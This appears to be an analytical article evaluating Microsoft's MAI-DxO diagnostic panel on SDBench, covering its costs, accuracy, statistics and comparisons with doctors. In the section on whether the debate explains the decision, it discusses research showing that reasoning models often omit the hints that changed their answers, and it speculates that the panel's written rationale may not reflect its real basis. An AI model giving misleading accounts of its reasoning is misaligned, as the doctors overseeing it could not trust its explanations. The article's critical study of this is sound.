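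- Budgeted: the panel has a maximum budget. It sees estimates of its spending so far and of each proposed test, and it can cancel tests after seeing the price.
- Unconstrained: the full panel works without a budget or price estimates, though Dr. Stewardship's part still discourages waste.
- Ensemble: several unconstrained panels work on the same case independently, and an additional panel picks the best of their diagnoses.

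The instant-answer version also helps check the benchmark. A high score would mean that either the case openings reveal too much or the model is recalling published cases.

The ensemble had the highest accuracy in the preprint. A language model can proceed differently each time it runs, so one panel may find a diagnosis that another missed. Nori and colleagues do not say how many panels they ran or how the final panel chooses between conflicting answers.

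Microsoft's researchers calculated the ensemble's bill by adding up the cost of every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once. If one panel orders a $100 blood test and a $2,000 biopsy, and another orders the same biopsy and a $300 X-ray, the combined bill is $2,400. In the preprint, the ensemble's average bill was only about 1.5 times that of a single unconstrained panel. Even with just two panels, about half of each one's spending must have gone on tests that both ordered.

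It is fair to count every test on the combined list, because a hospital that used the ensemble would have to carry them all out. But the panels don't share results, so one may order a biopsy that another's blood test has already made unnecessary.

The Gatekeeper could also generate different fictional results for two panels that order the same test. The final panel would then compare diagnoses for two slightly different patients. Nori and colleagues do not say whether the panels shared fictional results.

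### How to decide whether a test is worth its price

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before making a choice. A test has this value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the doctor does next.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A patient has either disease A, with a probability of 60%, or disease B, with a probability of 40%. A doctor who has to answer immediately will name A and be right 60% of the time. One available test costs $100 and is positive in 90% of patients with A and 20% of those with B. The other option is a $3,000 scan, which is positive in 95% of patients with A and 10% of those with B. With either one, the doctor should name A after a positive result and B after a negative one. The chance of a correct answer is then:

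P(correct) = P(A) × P(positive | A) + P(B) × P(negative | B)

$100 test: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.86

$3,000 scan: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.93

The cheap test raises the chance of a correct answer by 26 percentage points for $100. Choosing the scan instead adds another 7 points for $2,900 more. Whether the scan is worth the extra money depends on the harm a wrong diagnosis would do. If that harm can be expressed in money, it must exceed about $41,000 ($2,900 divided by 0.07) for the scan to be the better choice. The scan would be a waste for telling apart two mild conditions with the same treatment, but it would probably be worth the money for telling a cancer from a harmless cyst.

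Ordering both tests would be pointless here. If their results are independent for a given disease, the doctor should follow the scan whenever the two tests disagree, so the cheap test never changes the diagnosis and the chance of being right stays at 93%.

The same numbers show a weakness in stopping at a fixed level of certainty. After the $100 test, the leading diagnosis has a probability of 87% if the result is positive and 84% if it is negative. A panel with an 80% threshold would stop and one with a 90% threshold would keep investigating, whether the next test costs $30 or $3,000 and however dangerous a mistake would be. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Stewardship and the optional budget have to account for these factors.

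Older Bayesian programs could calculate the value of a test from tables of probabilities. MAI-DxO, as Nori and colleagues describe it, approximates this reasoning in prose. The model writes that a test is inexpensive or that a result would strongly support a diagnosis, but no part of the system multiplies probabilities or calculates an expected gain. Only the budgeted version receives price estimates. The other versions rely on the model's general knowledge, such as that a biopsy costs more than a blood count.

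박 reports that Microsoft says the newer system precisely measures the expected value and cost of tests. Actually calculating these values would be a substantial change from the preprint's design. SMARTmania says only that the agents consider whether each test is worthwhile, which they could do by reasoning in prose, without a calculation.

A language model that reasons in prose can generate questions that nobody anticipated, while older programs that work from tables can choose only among the questions and tests their designers entered. However, the language model's judgments are harder to check.

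SDBench charges per visit, not per question, so any extra question that might change the diagnosis is worth asking. In a real clinic, long lists of questions take time and can tire a sick patient.

### Two cases that went well

Nori and colleagues illustrate the approach with a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitizer. With only the baseline prompt, o3 fixed on the idea that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431.

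MAI-DxO considered poisoning from something in the hospital in its first round because of when the symptoms had started. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which the body produces when it breaks down the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitizers. MAI-DxO gave the correct diagnosis for $795.

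The saving came from asking a good question early. But the Gatekeeper supplied the patient's admission from a file that contained the answer. A real patient who has secretly drunk sanitizer on a ward may be confused or ashamed and may deny it. A doctor would then have to decide whether to order the toxic alcohol test anyway.

A question as specific as the one about hand sanitizer could also come from the published case, if that was in the model's training data. The same base model failed with the baseline prompt, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different prompts can bring out different things a model has learned.

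The *Science* study's example is a case of scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C. MAI-DxO's bill was about $1,100, and the comparison bill was about 7.6 times that, or roughly $8,400. Scurvy suits a system that asks questions before ordering tests. Its bleeding and bruising can suggest a blood disorder or inflamed blood vessels, which are both expensive to investigate. Questions about diet can point to the cause, and a blood test can confirm it.

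Nori and colleagues chose both cases, and neither is typical. In the preprint, o3 with the baseline prompt cost on average about 1.7 times as much as the unconstrained panel, and UA.News's figures for GPT-5 imply a ratio of about 1.6. The preprint does not describe a case in which the Dr. Stewardship role rejected a test that would have revealed the disease, though such a case would be just as informative.

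The baseline prompt probably accounts for some of the difference in cost. It instructs the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, without mentioning money, while MAI-DxO's prompts repeatedly call for cheaper options. The two systems in the hand-sanitizer case therefore differ in whether they were instructed to save money, as well as in whether they use a panel.

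### Whether the debate explains the decision

Nori and colleagues read some cases where the unconstrained panel and the baseline o3 disagreed. They concluded that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, and they credited Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger for this. Their explanation assumes that the written discussion reflects what actually led the model to its decision.

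The discussion probably has some influence, because a language model produces text piece by piece and everything it has already written affects what comes next. Once the model has written that bone changes would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, for example, it is more likely to order leg X-rays.

But a model can also write a plausible justification for a choice it made for other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint led the model to switch its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

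SDBench could produce a similar effect, although those models are older than GPT-5 and exam questions with planted hints are very different from a medical investigation. The opening about the 63-year-old woman ends with the words "A diagnosis was made", much as a journal summary might. A model could recognise the style, infer that the case comes from a series full of rare diseases and favour rare diagnoses. The panel's discussion might then cite only the medical findings. Nobody has shown that this happened, and reading the transcripts would not necessarily reveal it.

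OpenAI designed o3, the base model, to reason at length before it writes its visible answer, and does not show developers the full text of that reasoning. The model may therefore have settled on an action before it wrote the panel's lines. The two discussions in the Erdheim-Chester run are consistent with this. In both, Dr. Challenger's part raises an objection and immediately answers it, and Dr. Stewardship's part approves the order unchanged. However, two discussions from one successful run are too few to show how the panel usually behaves.

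Research on debates between language models gives another reason to be cautious about how much the arguing contributes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the possible benefit of having several copies of a model answer independently and vote from that of letting them discuss their answers. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone produced most of the improvement. The paper's mathematical model also implied that discussion by itself does not raise expected accuracy.

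This result applies more directly to MAI-DxO's ensemble, which also collects several independent answers, than to the five roles within a panel. It suggests that the ensemble's advantage comes mainly from repeated attempts. The five roles may help in ways those benchmarks could not measure, because SDBench, unlike them, requires a system to gather information. An instruction to look for contrary evidence can lead to a new test, which gives the model new information.

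Nori and colleagues do not report removing one role at a time and rerunning the cases, which would have measured each role's effect. Another test would be to give a single simulated doctor all the same instructions: keep a list of three diagnoses, look for contrary evidence, avoid waste and check the final answer. If that version did equally well, the performance would be due to the instructions, and the debate between roles would be unnecessary. Researchers could also edit one of Dr. Challenger's objections mid-run and see whether the system ordered a different test next.

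Outside researchers would need the panel's prompts to do this properly. *SDBench*, the benchmark's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, links to the prompts for the baseline agent, the Gatekeeper and the Judge. The released components that KultureGeek lists are also parts of the test, so researchers may have to reconstruct the panel from the preprint's description.

King and Nori argue that their approach makes the system easier to audit. A doctor who reads a transcript can check whether the biopsy findings support Erdheim-Chester disease and whether the panel overlooked a more likely diagnosis. These checks depend on the medical evidence, so they are useful even if the debate doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. However, the doctor cannot use them to determine whether the model would reason the same way about the next patient.

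## How accurate the system was and how much the orchestration adds

Microsoft tested each base model twice on the same cases, once with the baseline prompt and once inside MAI-DxO, so the difference in scores measures what the panel adds. On the NEJM cases, MAI-DxO without the ensemble added 3.3 percentage points of accuracy to o3, and MAI-DxO added 4.3 to GPT-5. The cost of the investigation fell by more than a third in both comparisons. Weaker models gained far more accuracy. On the emergency cases, the newest models gained almost nothing.

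### Accuracy and cost on the NEJM cases

The o3 results below come from Nori and colleagues, and the GPT-5 results come from reports about the *Science* paper. Costs are averages per case and cover visits and tests.

| Base model | Configuration | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Baseline prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 | MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 | MAI-DxO, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
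| o3 | MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 | Baseline prompt | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| GPT-5 | MAI-DxO, cheapest reported | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| GPT-5 | MAI-DxO, middle | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 | MAI-DxO, most accurate reported | 83.2% | $5,431 |

Some of the GPT-5 figures have better support than others. Inc. Russia and UA.News both give the baseline result and put MAI-DxO's saving at about $3,000 a case, which fits the $5,431 row. These sums are the prices of visits and tests, not computing costs, as Inc. Russia calls them. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, citing Reuters, describes configurations with about 81% accuracy at less than half the test cost of the comparison systems, which fits the $2,241 row. The $1,303 row has less support and is best treated as provisional.

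With 304 cases, one percentage point is about three cases. The baseline o3 was right in 239 cases, the budgeted panel in 243, the unconstrained panel in 249 and the ensemble in 260. GPT-5 went from 240 to 253.

The two columns of results have to be read together, because a system can usually become more accurate by ordering more tests, which adds to the cost. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as accurate and costs less. The configurations that no other dominates form the accuracy–cost frontier, also called a Pareto frontier. All three MAI-DxO configurations dominate the baseline o3. None of the three dominates another, because the more accurate ones cost more.

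Those steps are expensive. Moving from the budgeted to the unconstrained panel adds $2,339 per case and gains six correct diagnoses in 304 cases, at roughly $118,000 each. Moving on to the ensemble gains eleven more at about $68,000 each. With GPT-5, going from the middle configuration to the most accurate one costs about $139,000 per additional correct diagnosis. These figures are rough because they depend on a handful of cases, but they show that much of the extra testing in the expensive configurations confirms diagnoses the cheaper one already had right.

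With the baseline prompt, more accurate models generally spent more. Nori and colleagues found accuracy of 30–50% among models that ordered few tests and 70–79% among those that spent $4,000 to $7,900 a case. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, for example, was right 49.3% of the time at $2,745 a case. The researchers called the weaker models' low spending a false economy, because these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have found the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception to the pattern, as it was both more accurate and cheaper than Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus.

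The budgeted panel is an exception to this link between spending and accuracy. It cost less than GPT-4o and its accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher, even though the model it used cost $7,850 a case without the panel. This is the strongest result for MAI-DxO in the preprint. The team tried more than one budget and highlighted this configuration in the text, which may slightly exaggerate the exact figure, but a 70% saving is far too large to come from that selection.

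Accuracy also held up on the 56 hidden cases. MAI-DxO with o3 got 47 of them right (83.9%), compared with 81.9% on the full set. A sample this small can do little more than rule out a very large drop in accuracy on unseen cases.

### Whether the gain for o3 could be luck

A lead of ten cases out of 304 could arise by chance. Language models vary from run to run, and even two runs with an identical prompt would disagree on some diagnoses. To check this, Nori and colleagues used a one-sided paired permutation test, which works as follows:

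1. Record, for each case, whether the baseline model was right and whether MAI-DxO was right. Subtract one total from the other. For the unconstrained panel with o3, the lead is ten cases.
2. Suppose that MAI-DxO makes no difference. The two results for any one case could then just as well have carried each other's labels, so flip a coin for each case and swap the labels if it lands heads.
3. Work out the lead again from the shuffled labels, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
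4. Count how often a shuffled lead is at least as large as the real one:

p = (shuffles with a lead of ten or more) ÷ 10,000

A small p means chance alone would rarely produce such a lead. "Paired" means the test compares the two versions case by case, which removes the effect of differences in case difficulty. "One-sided" means the test counts only leads in MAI-DxO's favour.

The p-value depends only on the cases where one version was right and the other was wrong, because swapping two identical results changes nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only MAI-DxO was right in 30 cases and only the baseline was right in 20. Fifty coin flips give 30 or more heads about 10% of the time, so p is about 0.10 and the lead is weak evidence that MAI-DxO is better. If the split were 15 to 5, the lead would still be ten cases, but p would be about 0.02.

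The unconstrained panel's accuracy gains were statistically significant (p below 0.005) for every model in the comparison except o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Nori and colleagues do not give the p-value for o3 or the number of disagreements. The same test, applied to the dollar difference in each case instead of right or wrong answers, showed significant savings for both o3 and o4-mini (p below 0.005). The preprint therefore establishes that a single panel made o3's investigations cheaper, but leaves open whether it made o3's diagnoses better.

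The panel may still have had an effect, even though the result was not significant. With the hypothetical 30–20 split, the data would be consistent with anything from a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy to a gain of about eight. For the other models, a two-sided test would roughly double the p-values but leave them below 0.01, so the use of a one-sided test matters little.

With GPT-5, MAI-DxO's lead in the *Science* paper is only slightly larger, at 13 cases. If the two versions' results differed on 51 cases and MAI-DxO was right on 32 of them, the test would give a p of about 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. A gain of this size is plausible, but one run on 304 cases is too little to measure it precisely.

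The o3 ensemble did show a significant gain in accuracy, diagnosing 21 more cases correctly than the baseline. But it ran several panels on each case and chose among their answers, while the baseline model had one attempt. The ensemble's lead over a single panel was 11 cases, so about half the gain may come from having more attempts. A fairer comparison would have run the o3 baseline several times and added a final step to choose the best diagnosis, but the preprint doesn't include one. Those runs would very likely have cost more than the ensemble's $7,184, even with duplicate tests counted once, because each baseline run cost $7,850.

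### How much of the accuracy comes from the base model

The 11-point gain that Microsoft advertises is an average across models of very different strength. Nori and colleagues found the largest gains among the weaker models, so the average depends heavily on which models they included. They also limit the claim to "all sufficiently capable foundation models" without saying how capable a model must be. A hospital would presumably run the system on the strongest model it could get, so its gain would probably be smaller than 11 points.

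The *Science* paper shows a similar spread, though with one surprising result. The figures below come from Inc. Russia and Punto Informatico.

| Base model | Cases | Baseline prompt | MAI-DxO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | NEJM | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 78.9% | 83.2% | about 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | NEJM | 72% | nearly 87% | about 15 |
| GPT-5 | Emergency | close to 80% | 80.3% | slight |
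| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% | close to 0 |

Four outlets report these numbers, but this is weak confirmation because all four probably drew on one article. UA.News and Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) both cite TechCrunch, and the other two give the same figures in much the same order.

Qubit concludes that most of the improvement comes from better language models and that Microsoft's system adds less. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 gives a rough check. GPT-5 inside MAI-DxO scores about 37 points higher than Gemini with the baseline prompt. If the switch to GPT-5 comes first, it adds 32.5 points, and MAI-DxO then adds only 4.3. If MAI-DxO comes first, it adds about 22.5 points, and the switch to GPT-5 then adds about 14.

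The base model therefore accounts for 88% of the improvement if the model is changed first and 39% if the instructions are changed first. The shares differ because a better model and better instructions correct many of the same mistakes, and whichever change is made first is credited with correcting them. The model's average share is a little under two-thirds. Qubit's conclusion is reasonable on these figures, though less clear-cut than it sounds. GPT-5 with the baseline prompt also beat Gemini with the whole panel by ten points, which further supports the conclusion.

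Among OpenAI's recent models, however, GPT-5 diagnosed just one more case with the baseline prompt than o3 had in the preprint (78.9% against 78.6%), and GPT-5.5 did worse than either, at 72%. With MAI-DxO, accuracy rose from 81.9% for o3 (leaving out its ensemble result) to 83.2% for GPT-5 and nearly 87% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 probably doesn't know less medicine than o3. More likely, the baseline prompt failed to bring out what GPT-5.5 could do, in which case a baseline score is a poor measure of the base model's contribution. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues had similarly hypothesised that with a simple prompt, models fall back on habits from the later stages of training, which prepare them for general use, and that MAI-DxO may override those habits. The comparison between o3 and the later models is loose, though, because the Gatekeeper, the Judge or the prompts may have changed between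 the two papers.

### Whether the models are close to a ceiling

According to Inc. Russia, Microsoft's researchers say the gains are small because improvements naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum accuracy, and a spokesperson added that MAI-DxO addresses the broader problem of optimising accuracy and cost together.

A model that is already right 79% of the time can gain at most 21 points, while one at 46% can gain 54, so stronger models necessarily have less room to improve. This limit may or may not explain why GPT-5 gained so little.

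GPT-5.5 is the best test of that explanation, since Microsoft ran it on the same 304 cases. It had a lower baseline than GPT-5 and gained more, which is consistent with that explanation. But GPT-5.5 finished at nearly 87%, and the o3 ensemble had reached 85.5% in the preprint. The benchmark's ceiling must be at least as high as GPT-5.5's score, so GPT-5 inside MAI-DxO, which finished almost four points lower, still had room to improve.

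MAI-DxO removed different shares of errors from different models. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rate from 53.6% to about 31%, a reduction of about 42%. The same proportional reduction would have raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 9 points and GPT-5.5's by about 12, but they actually gained 4 and 15. The gains must therefore depend on something besides how far each model started from perfect accuracy.

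It may well be true, as Microsoft could argue, that each model's accuracy has a limit set by what the model knows, and that GPT-5 was close to its own. But without an independent measure of that limit, any small gain can count as evidence that the model had reached it. One way to measure the limit would be to give GPT-5 all the findings in each case at once and ask for the diagnosis. If it got 84% right, a panel that reached 83.2% by asking questions would have little left to gain, whereas a score of 95% would mean the panel was missing diagnoses the model could make.

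It is also unclear why GPT-5.5 did so badly without the panel. It could have stopped too early, ordered plenty of tests but the wrong ones, or given diagnoses too vague for the Judge to score as a 4. MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.5 alone and cost slightly less, which suggests that the baseline's problem was poor choices or poorly worded answers rather than too little testing. Reading the 85 or so cases that the baseline got wrong would show whether the choices or the wording were at fault.

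### Why the emergency cases showed almost no gain

The ceiling explanation has better support in the emergency cases. As the second section explained, clinicians corrected 13 of the 71 reference diagnoses they checked. If the other 417 records contain errors at the same rate, about 76 of the 488 references are still wrong, and a system that always named the true disease would score about 84%. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% both with and without MAI-DxO.

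The match is close, but 71 records are too few to fix the ceiling precisely. Given the error rate among them, the rate in the other 417 could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%. That would leave between about 46 and 121 wrong references among the 488, which puts the ceiling between about 75% and 91%. A system can also match a wrong reference diagnosis if the record misleads it as it misled the hospital's doctors, so its score could exceed the ceiling. GPT-5 again had some room to improve, because GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher.

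A simpler reason may be that emergency patients mostly have more common diseases than the patients in the NEJM series, and the usual tests for a complaint often reveal them. A model with a plain prompt will order those tests anyway. MAI-DxO's extra instructions, such as looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis, are most useful when the first guess is likely to be wrong. If so, the panel would help mainly with difficult cases and add little on routine ones, however accurate the reference diagnoses were.

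Scores for weaker models on the emergency cases would help separate these explanations. Qubit mentions the missing gain only for the newer models. If Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 20 points on the emergency cases as well, then the panel does help with more common diseases, and the strong models were already scoring near the maximum. If it gained only two or three, the panel probably can't help much with cases like these.

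The spokesperson's point about cost does not apply to the emergency cases. MAI-DxO brought no notable saving there with GPT-5, and costs with GPT-5.5 were similar whether or not it was used. The large savings come from the NEJM cases, where baseline models spent around $8,000 looking for rare diseases. There may be much less unnecessary spending to cut when the diseases are more common.

### Whether a better prompt would close the gap

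The preprint's baseline prompt is a few short sentences, mostly about how to format a question, a test order and a diagnosis. Its only advice on how to investigate is to ask enough questions and order enough tests. Nori and colleagues used a simple, uniform prompt to compare models from different companies fairly. It works well for that purpose, but it is a much weaker baseline for judging what the simulated panel of doctors adds.

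MAI-DxO's prompts differ from the baseline prompt in many ways, including the ranked list of diagnoses and the second check on the answer. The team also developed them on 248 of the cases, while the preprint doesn't indicate that anyone tuned the baseline prompt. Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) reports that the *Science* paper attributes the better accuracy and lower costs to the division of tasks among agents. Comparing a tuned system with a bare prompt cannot establish that, because any of the other differences could be responsible.

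The comparison is most unfair on cost, which the baseline prompt never mentions. Without a reason to save money, the model will order any test that might help, and the instruction to order enough tests encourages it to order more. The 40% saving with o3 is therefore partly due to MAI-DxO being told to consider cost when the baseline was not. Adding one sentence to the baseline prompt, such as "each test has a price, so order only those that could change your diagnosis", might achieve a good part of the same saving.

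That sentence would probably not recover all of the saving. The budgeted panel's price estimates and spending limit cut the cost with o3 from $4,735 to $2,396. A fair test of the budgeted version would give the baseline model the same estimates and the same chance to cancel tests. Any saving that remained would be due to the panel itself.

How much a better prompt could improve accuracy depends on the model. With o3 there is hardly a gap to close, since the single panel's lead was not statistically significant. GPT-5's gap of 13 cases is small enough that an instruction to list alternatives and double-check might remove most of it. If GPT-5.5 scored 72% because the terse prompt suited it poorly, a few more lines of ordinary instruction could bring it into the eighties. A short prompt might not be enough for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained over 20 points with the panel, and Nori and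 colleagues think that weaker models need the panel's structure to support reasoning they struggle to do alone.

In the preprint, MAI-DxO is itself largely a long prompt to one model. If a better prompt did as well, the accuracy figures would still stand, and the result would confirm that good instructions work. But it would undercut King and Nori's stronger claim that orchestration would be critical in complex clinical work. If one careful paragraph gives the same results, hospitals with good instructions can do without an orchestrator, and a competitor could match Microsoft's system in an afternoon.

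Nori and colleagues could write several single prompts, tune them on the same 248 development cases, and score the best one on cases not used for tuning. They put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 a case, so even if a newer model cost ten times as much, running a better prompt on all 304 cases would cost under $500.

### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Microsoft itself ran every comparison above between MAI-DxO and a plain prompt. An outside group may have to reconstruct the panel to repeat them, because the components Microsoft has released do not include the panel's full prompts. A reconstruction that matched Microsoft's gains would still be informative, but if it fell short, nobody could tell whether the original result was fragile or the reconstruction was bad.

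The closest independent evidence is for a model working alone. In the Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess study from April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model older than o3, nurses' notes from patients' arrival in the emergency department. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 real cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. Michigan Public reports that across the study's experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors and the earlier GPT-4.

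This supports the view that most of the system's accuracy comes from the base model. Without a panel, a budget tracker or a devil's advocate role, a model still outperformed the doctors in the study, and a newer model outperformed an older one. The 67% is not comparable with MAI-DxO's 80.3%, because o1-preview worked from the first notes alone and could not order tests. The study also did not test an orchestrated version of the same model, so it gives no estimate of how much a panel would have added.

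With o3, only the ensemble improved accuracy significantly. This also fits the finding by Choi, Zhu and Li, described in the previous section, that repeated attempts help more than debate.

### Newer base models

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year before the *Science* paper, and much stronger general models have appeared since. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 59 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from nine tests, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. The index does not measure step-by-step diagnosis, so these scores do not show how well the models would perform on SDBench.

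A stronger base model will probably raise MAI-DxO's score on the NEJM cases, as successive models from o3 to GPT-5.5 did. The panel's own contribution is much harder to predict. The panel added little to GPT-5's accuracy but saved about $3,000 a case, whereas it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 15 points and saved almost no money.

The panel runs on any of these models without retraining, and Nori and colleagues argue that such a design spares hospitals from having to "version chase" each new release. But the panel's benefit changed so much between two successive OpenAI models that a hospital could not assume it would carry over. The hospital would have to test each new model with and without the panel, ideally on cases like its own, before deciding whether to keep the panel.

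## How the doctors were tested and whether the comparison is fair

MAI-DxO's accuracy hardly changed between the preprint and the *Science* paper, but its advertised lead fell from more than four times the doctors' accuracy to a little over twice. Most of that change came from letting the doctors look things up. The size of the lead therefore depends on which doctors Microsoft tested and what it allowed them to do.

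### The doctors in the preprint

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors practising in the United States or Britain, of whom 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years. Each doctor saw the same openings as the AI systems and typed questions and test orders to the same Gatekeeper in a chat window. The cases came in a different random order for each doctor, so that tiredness would not always affect the same ones. The doctors did not learn whether their answers were right.

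The doctors made 764 diagnoses on the 56 hidden cases, an average of 36 per doctor and about 14 per case. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about seven hours per doctor in total. They were right 19.9% of the time, or in roughly 152 of the 764 attempts, and their average bill was $2,963 per case.

The best doctor was right 41% of the time. If that doctor attempted about 36 cases, someone with a true accuracy of 20% would rarely score that high by luck, so some participants were probably much better at the task than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o with the baseline prompt was still more accurate than this doctor (49.3%) and cost less. The o3 model with the same prompt scored nearly four times the doctors' average. The gap between doctors and AI on this benchmark therefore comes mainly from the language models and would exist without Microsoft's simulated panel.

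The doctors worked from memory alone. Nori and colleagues banned search engines because the NEJM cases are online and a doctor could have found the published answer. They also banned language models, including the AI summaries in some search engines, to measure what the doctors could do by themselves.

This is a good reason to ban open searching, but a weaker one for banning every reference. A textbook printed in 2023 cannot contain the answer to a case published in 2025. Nori and colleagues could have given the doctors a fixed set of offline references, which would have kept the answers hidden and been closer to the doctors' normal tools.

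When the preprint came out, David Sontag, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that the doctors had no tools to help them, which may not reflect daily practice (DonanımHaber, *Microsoft, doktorlardan 4 kat daha başarılı devrimsel bir yapay zeka geliştirdi*). Microsoft had acknowledged that the doctors worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI, and that the test covered only complex cases (Mikhail, 2025, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times*).

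### The doctors who could look things up

The *Science* paper answers Sontag's objection. It involved 40 doctors, again generalists, and included an open-book condition in which they could consult references. KSL reports that they used textbooks and the internet. The doctors' accuracy on the NEJM cases was 22% closed-book and 36.1% open-book. On the emergency cases, it was 46.8% open-book.

If the doctors in the two conditions were equally able, using references raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points. That is a large gain, since it means about four in ten of their correct open-book answers depended on looking something up. But it narrowed the gap with MAI-DxO by only about a quarter, from 61 points to 47.

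References help most once a doctor has a diagnosis to check. A doctor who suspects Erdheim-Chester disease can quickly find out that it thickens the leg bones and order an X-ray. If the doctor has never heard of the disease, they have to search for a combination of symptoms and hope it appears in the results, and they can only do that if they have asked the Gatekeeper about the right symptoms.

Internet access also brings back the problem that led to the original ban. Doctors who found the published case would have scored higher without diagnosing anything. This can't explain MAI-DxO's lead, because it would have made the doctors look better than they were. The score also limits how often it could have happened. Suppose that references were useless except for finding the published answer, and that doctors found it in a share *f* of cases:

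0.22 × (1 − *f*) + *f* = 0.361, so *f* ≈ 0.18

Even on that extreme assumption, doctors found the answer in fewer than one case in five. The true share was probably much lower, because references must also have helped in the ordinary way.

The emergency cases are a better test of generalists because most of the patients have more common diseases. The doctors did better on these cases but still missed more than half. Errors in the reference diagnoses account for part of this, but they cannot explain most of the gap between the doctors and MAI-DxO, which scored 80.3% against the same references.

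### What is left of "four times"

King and Nori wrote in 2025 that MAI-DxO's accuracy was "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The preprint's figures support that ratio, though it compares the AI's score on 304 cases with the doctors' score on 56. On the same 56 cases, the unconstrained panel with o3 got 83.9% right, which is still 4.2 times the doctors' 19.9%. AI systems tended to do slightly better on these newer cases, so the mismatch did not inflate the ratio.

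Against open-book doctors, the ratio falls to 2.3 on the NEJM cases and 1.7 on the emergency cases. Ratios are also very sensitive to changes in the lower score when that score is small. If the preprint's doctors had scored ten percentage points higher, "four times" would have become "nearly three times" with no change in the AI's diagnoses. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret. MAI-DxO would correctly diagnose about 47 more of every 100 NEJM cases than an open-book generalist, and about 33 more of every 100 emergency cases.

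The preprint's 20% cost saving and its 85.5% accuracy come from different configurations, and the more accurate one cost 2.4 times what the doctors spent. The run that most closely matches the doctors' conditions used the 56 hidden cases and made one request at a time. It cost $3,991 a case, about a third more than the doctors spent.

In that run, MAI-DxO cost a third more than the doctors but was still good value, because it was right four times as often. Dividing the average bill by accuracy gives a cost per correct diagnosis of about $14,900 for the doctors and $4,800 for MAI-DxO. In a real hospital, the doctors' costs would be higher, because someone would keep investigating the patients whose first diagnosis was wrong.

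IBTimes UK reports that in the *Science* paper, MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors'. That cannot plausibly describe the configuration that scored 83.2%, which cost $5,431 a case. The doctors would have had to spend at least $10,900 a case, more than three times as much as the doctors in the preprint. The ratio fits the two cheaper configurations much better. If the doctors spent about $4,500 a case, the $2,241 configuration would cost half as much and the $1,303 one a little under a third. If so, the most accurate version again cost more than the doctors' tests, and the savings again came from slightly less accurate versions.

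Eric Topol, a cardiologist who founded the Scripps Research Translational Institute, viewed the preprint more favourably and, Mediafax reports, called it a landmark. He accepted that the tests had not taken place in real medical practice, but considered them the first convincing evidence that generative AI could improve both the accuracy and the cost of diagnosis. Nori and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgments for sharing his insights, so he was not a complete outsider. His judgment on accuracy has held up well, because it doesn't depend on whether the system was four times as accurate as the doctors or twice as accurate. The evidence on cost is weaker, because the savings depend on list prices and on the configuration chosen.

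### Generalists alone with cases that hospitals give to specialists

In normal practice, few of the patients in the NEJM series would rely on one generalist for a final diagnosis. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases, and that Microsoft did not compare its system with either.

Nori and colleagues reply that the case series covers too many branches of medicine for a specialist to be the natural comparison. A cardiologist would know the heart cases well but not a newborn's hormone-producing tumour. The researchers also acknowledge that generalists might refer the harder cases. In their example, a primary care doctor forms some first ideas about a patient with an undiagnosed cancer, then calls in an oncologist, who oversees the advanced tests.

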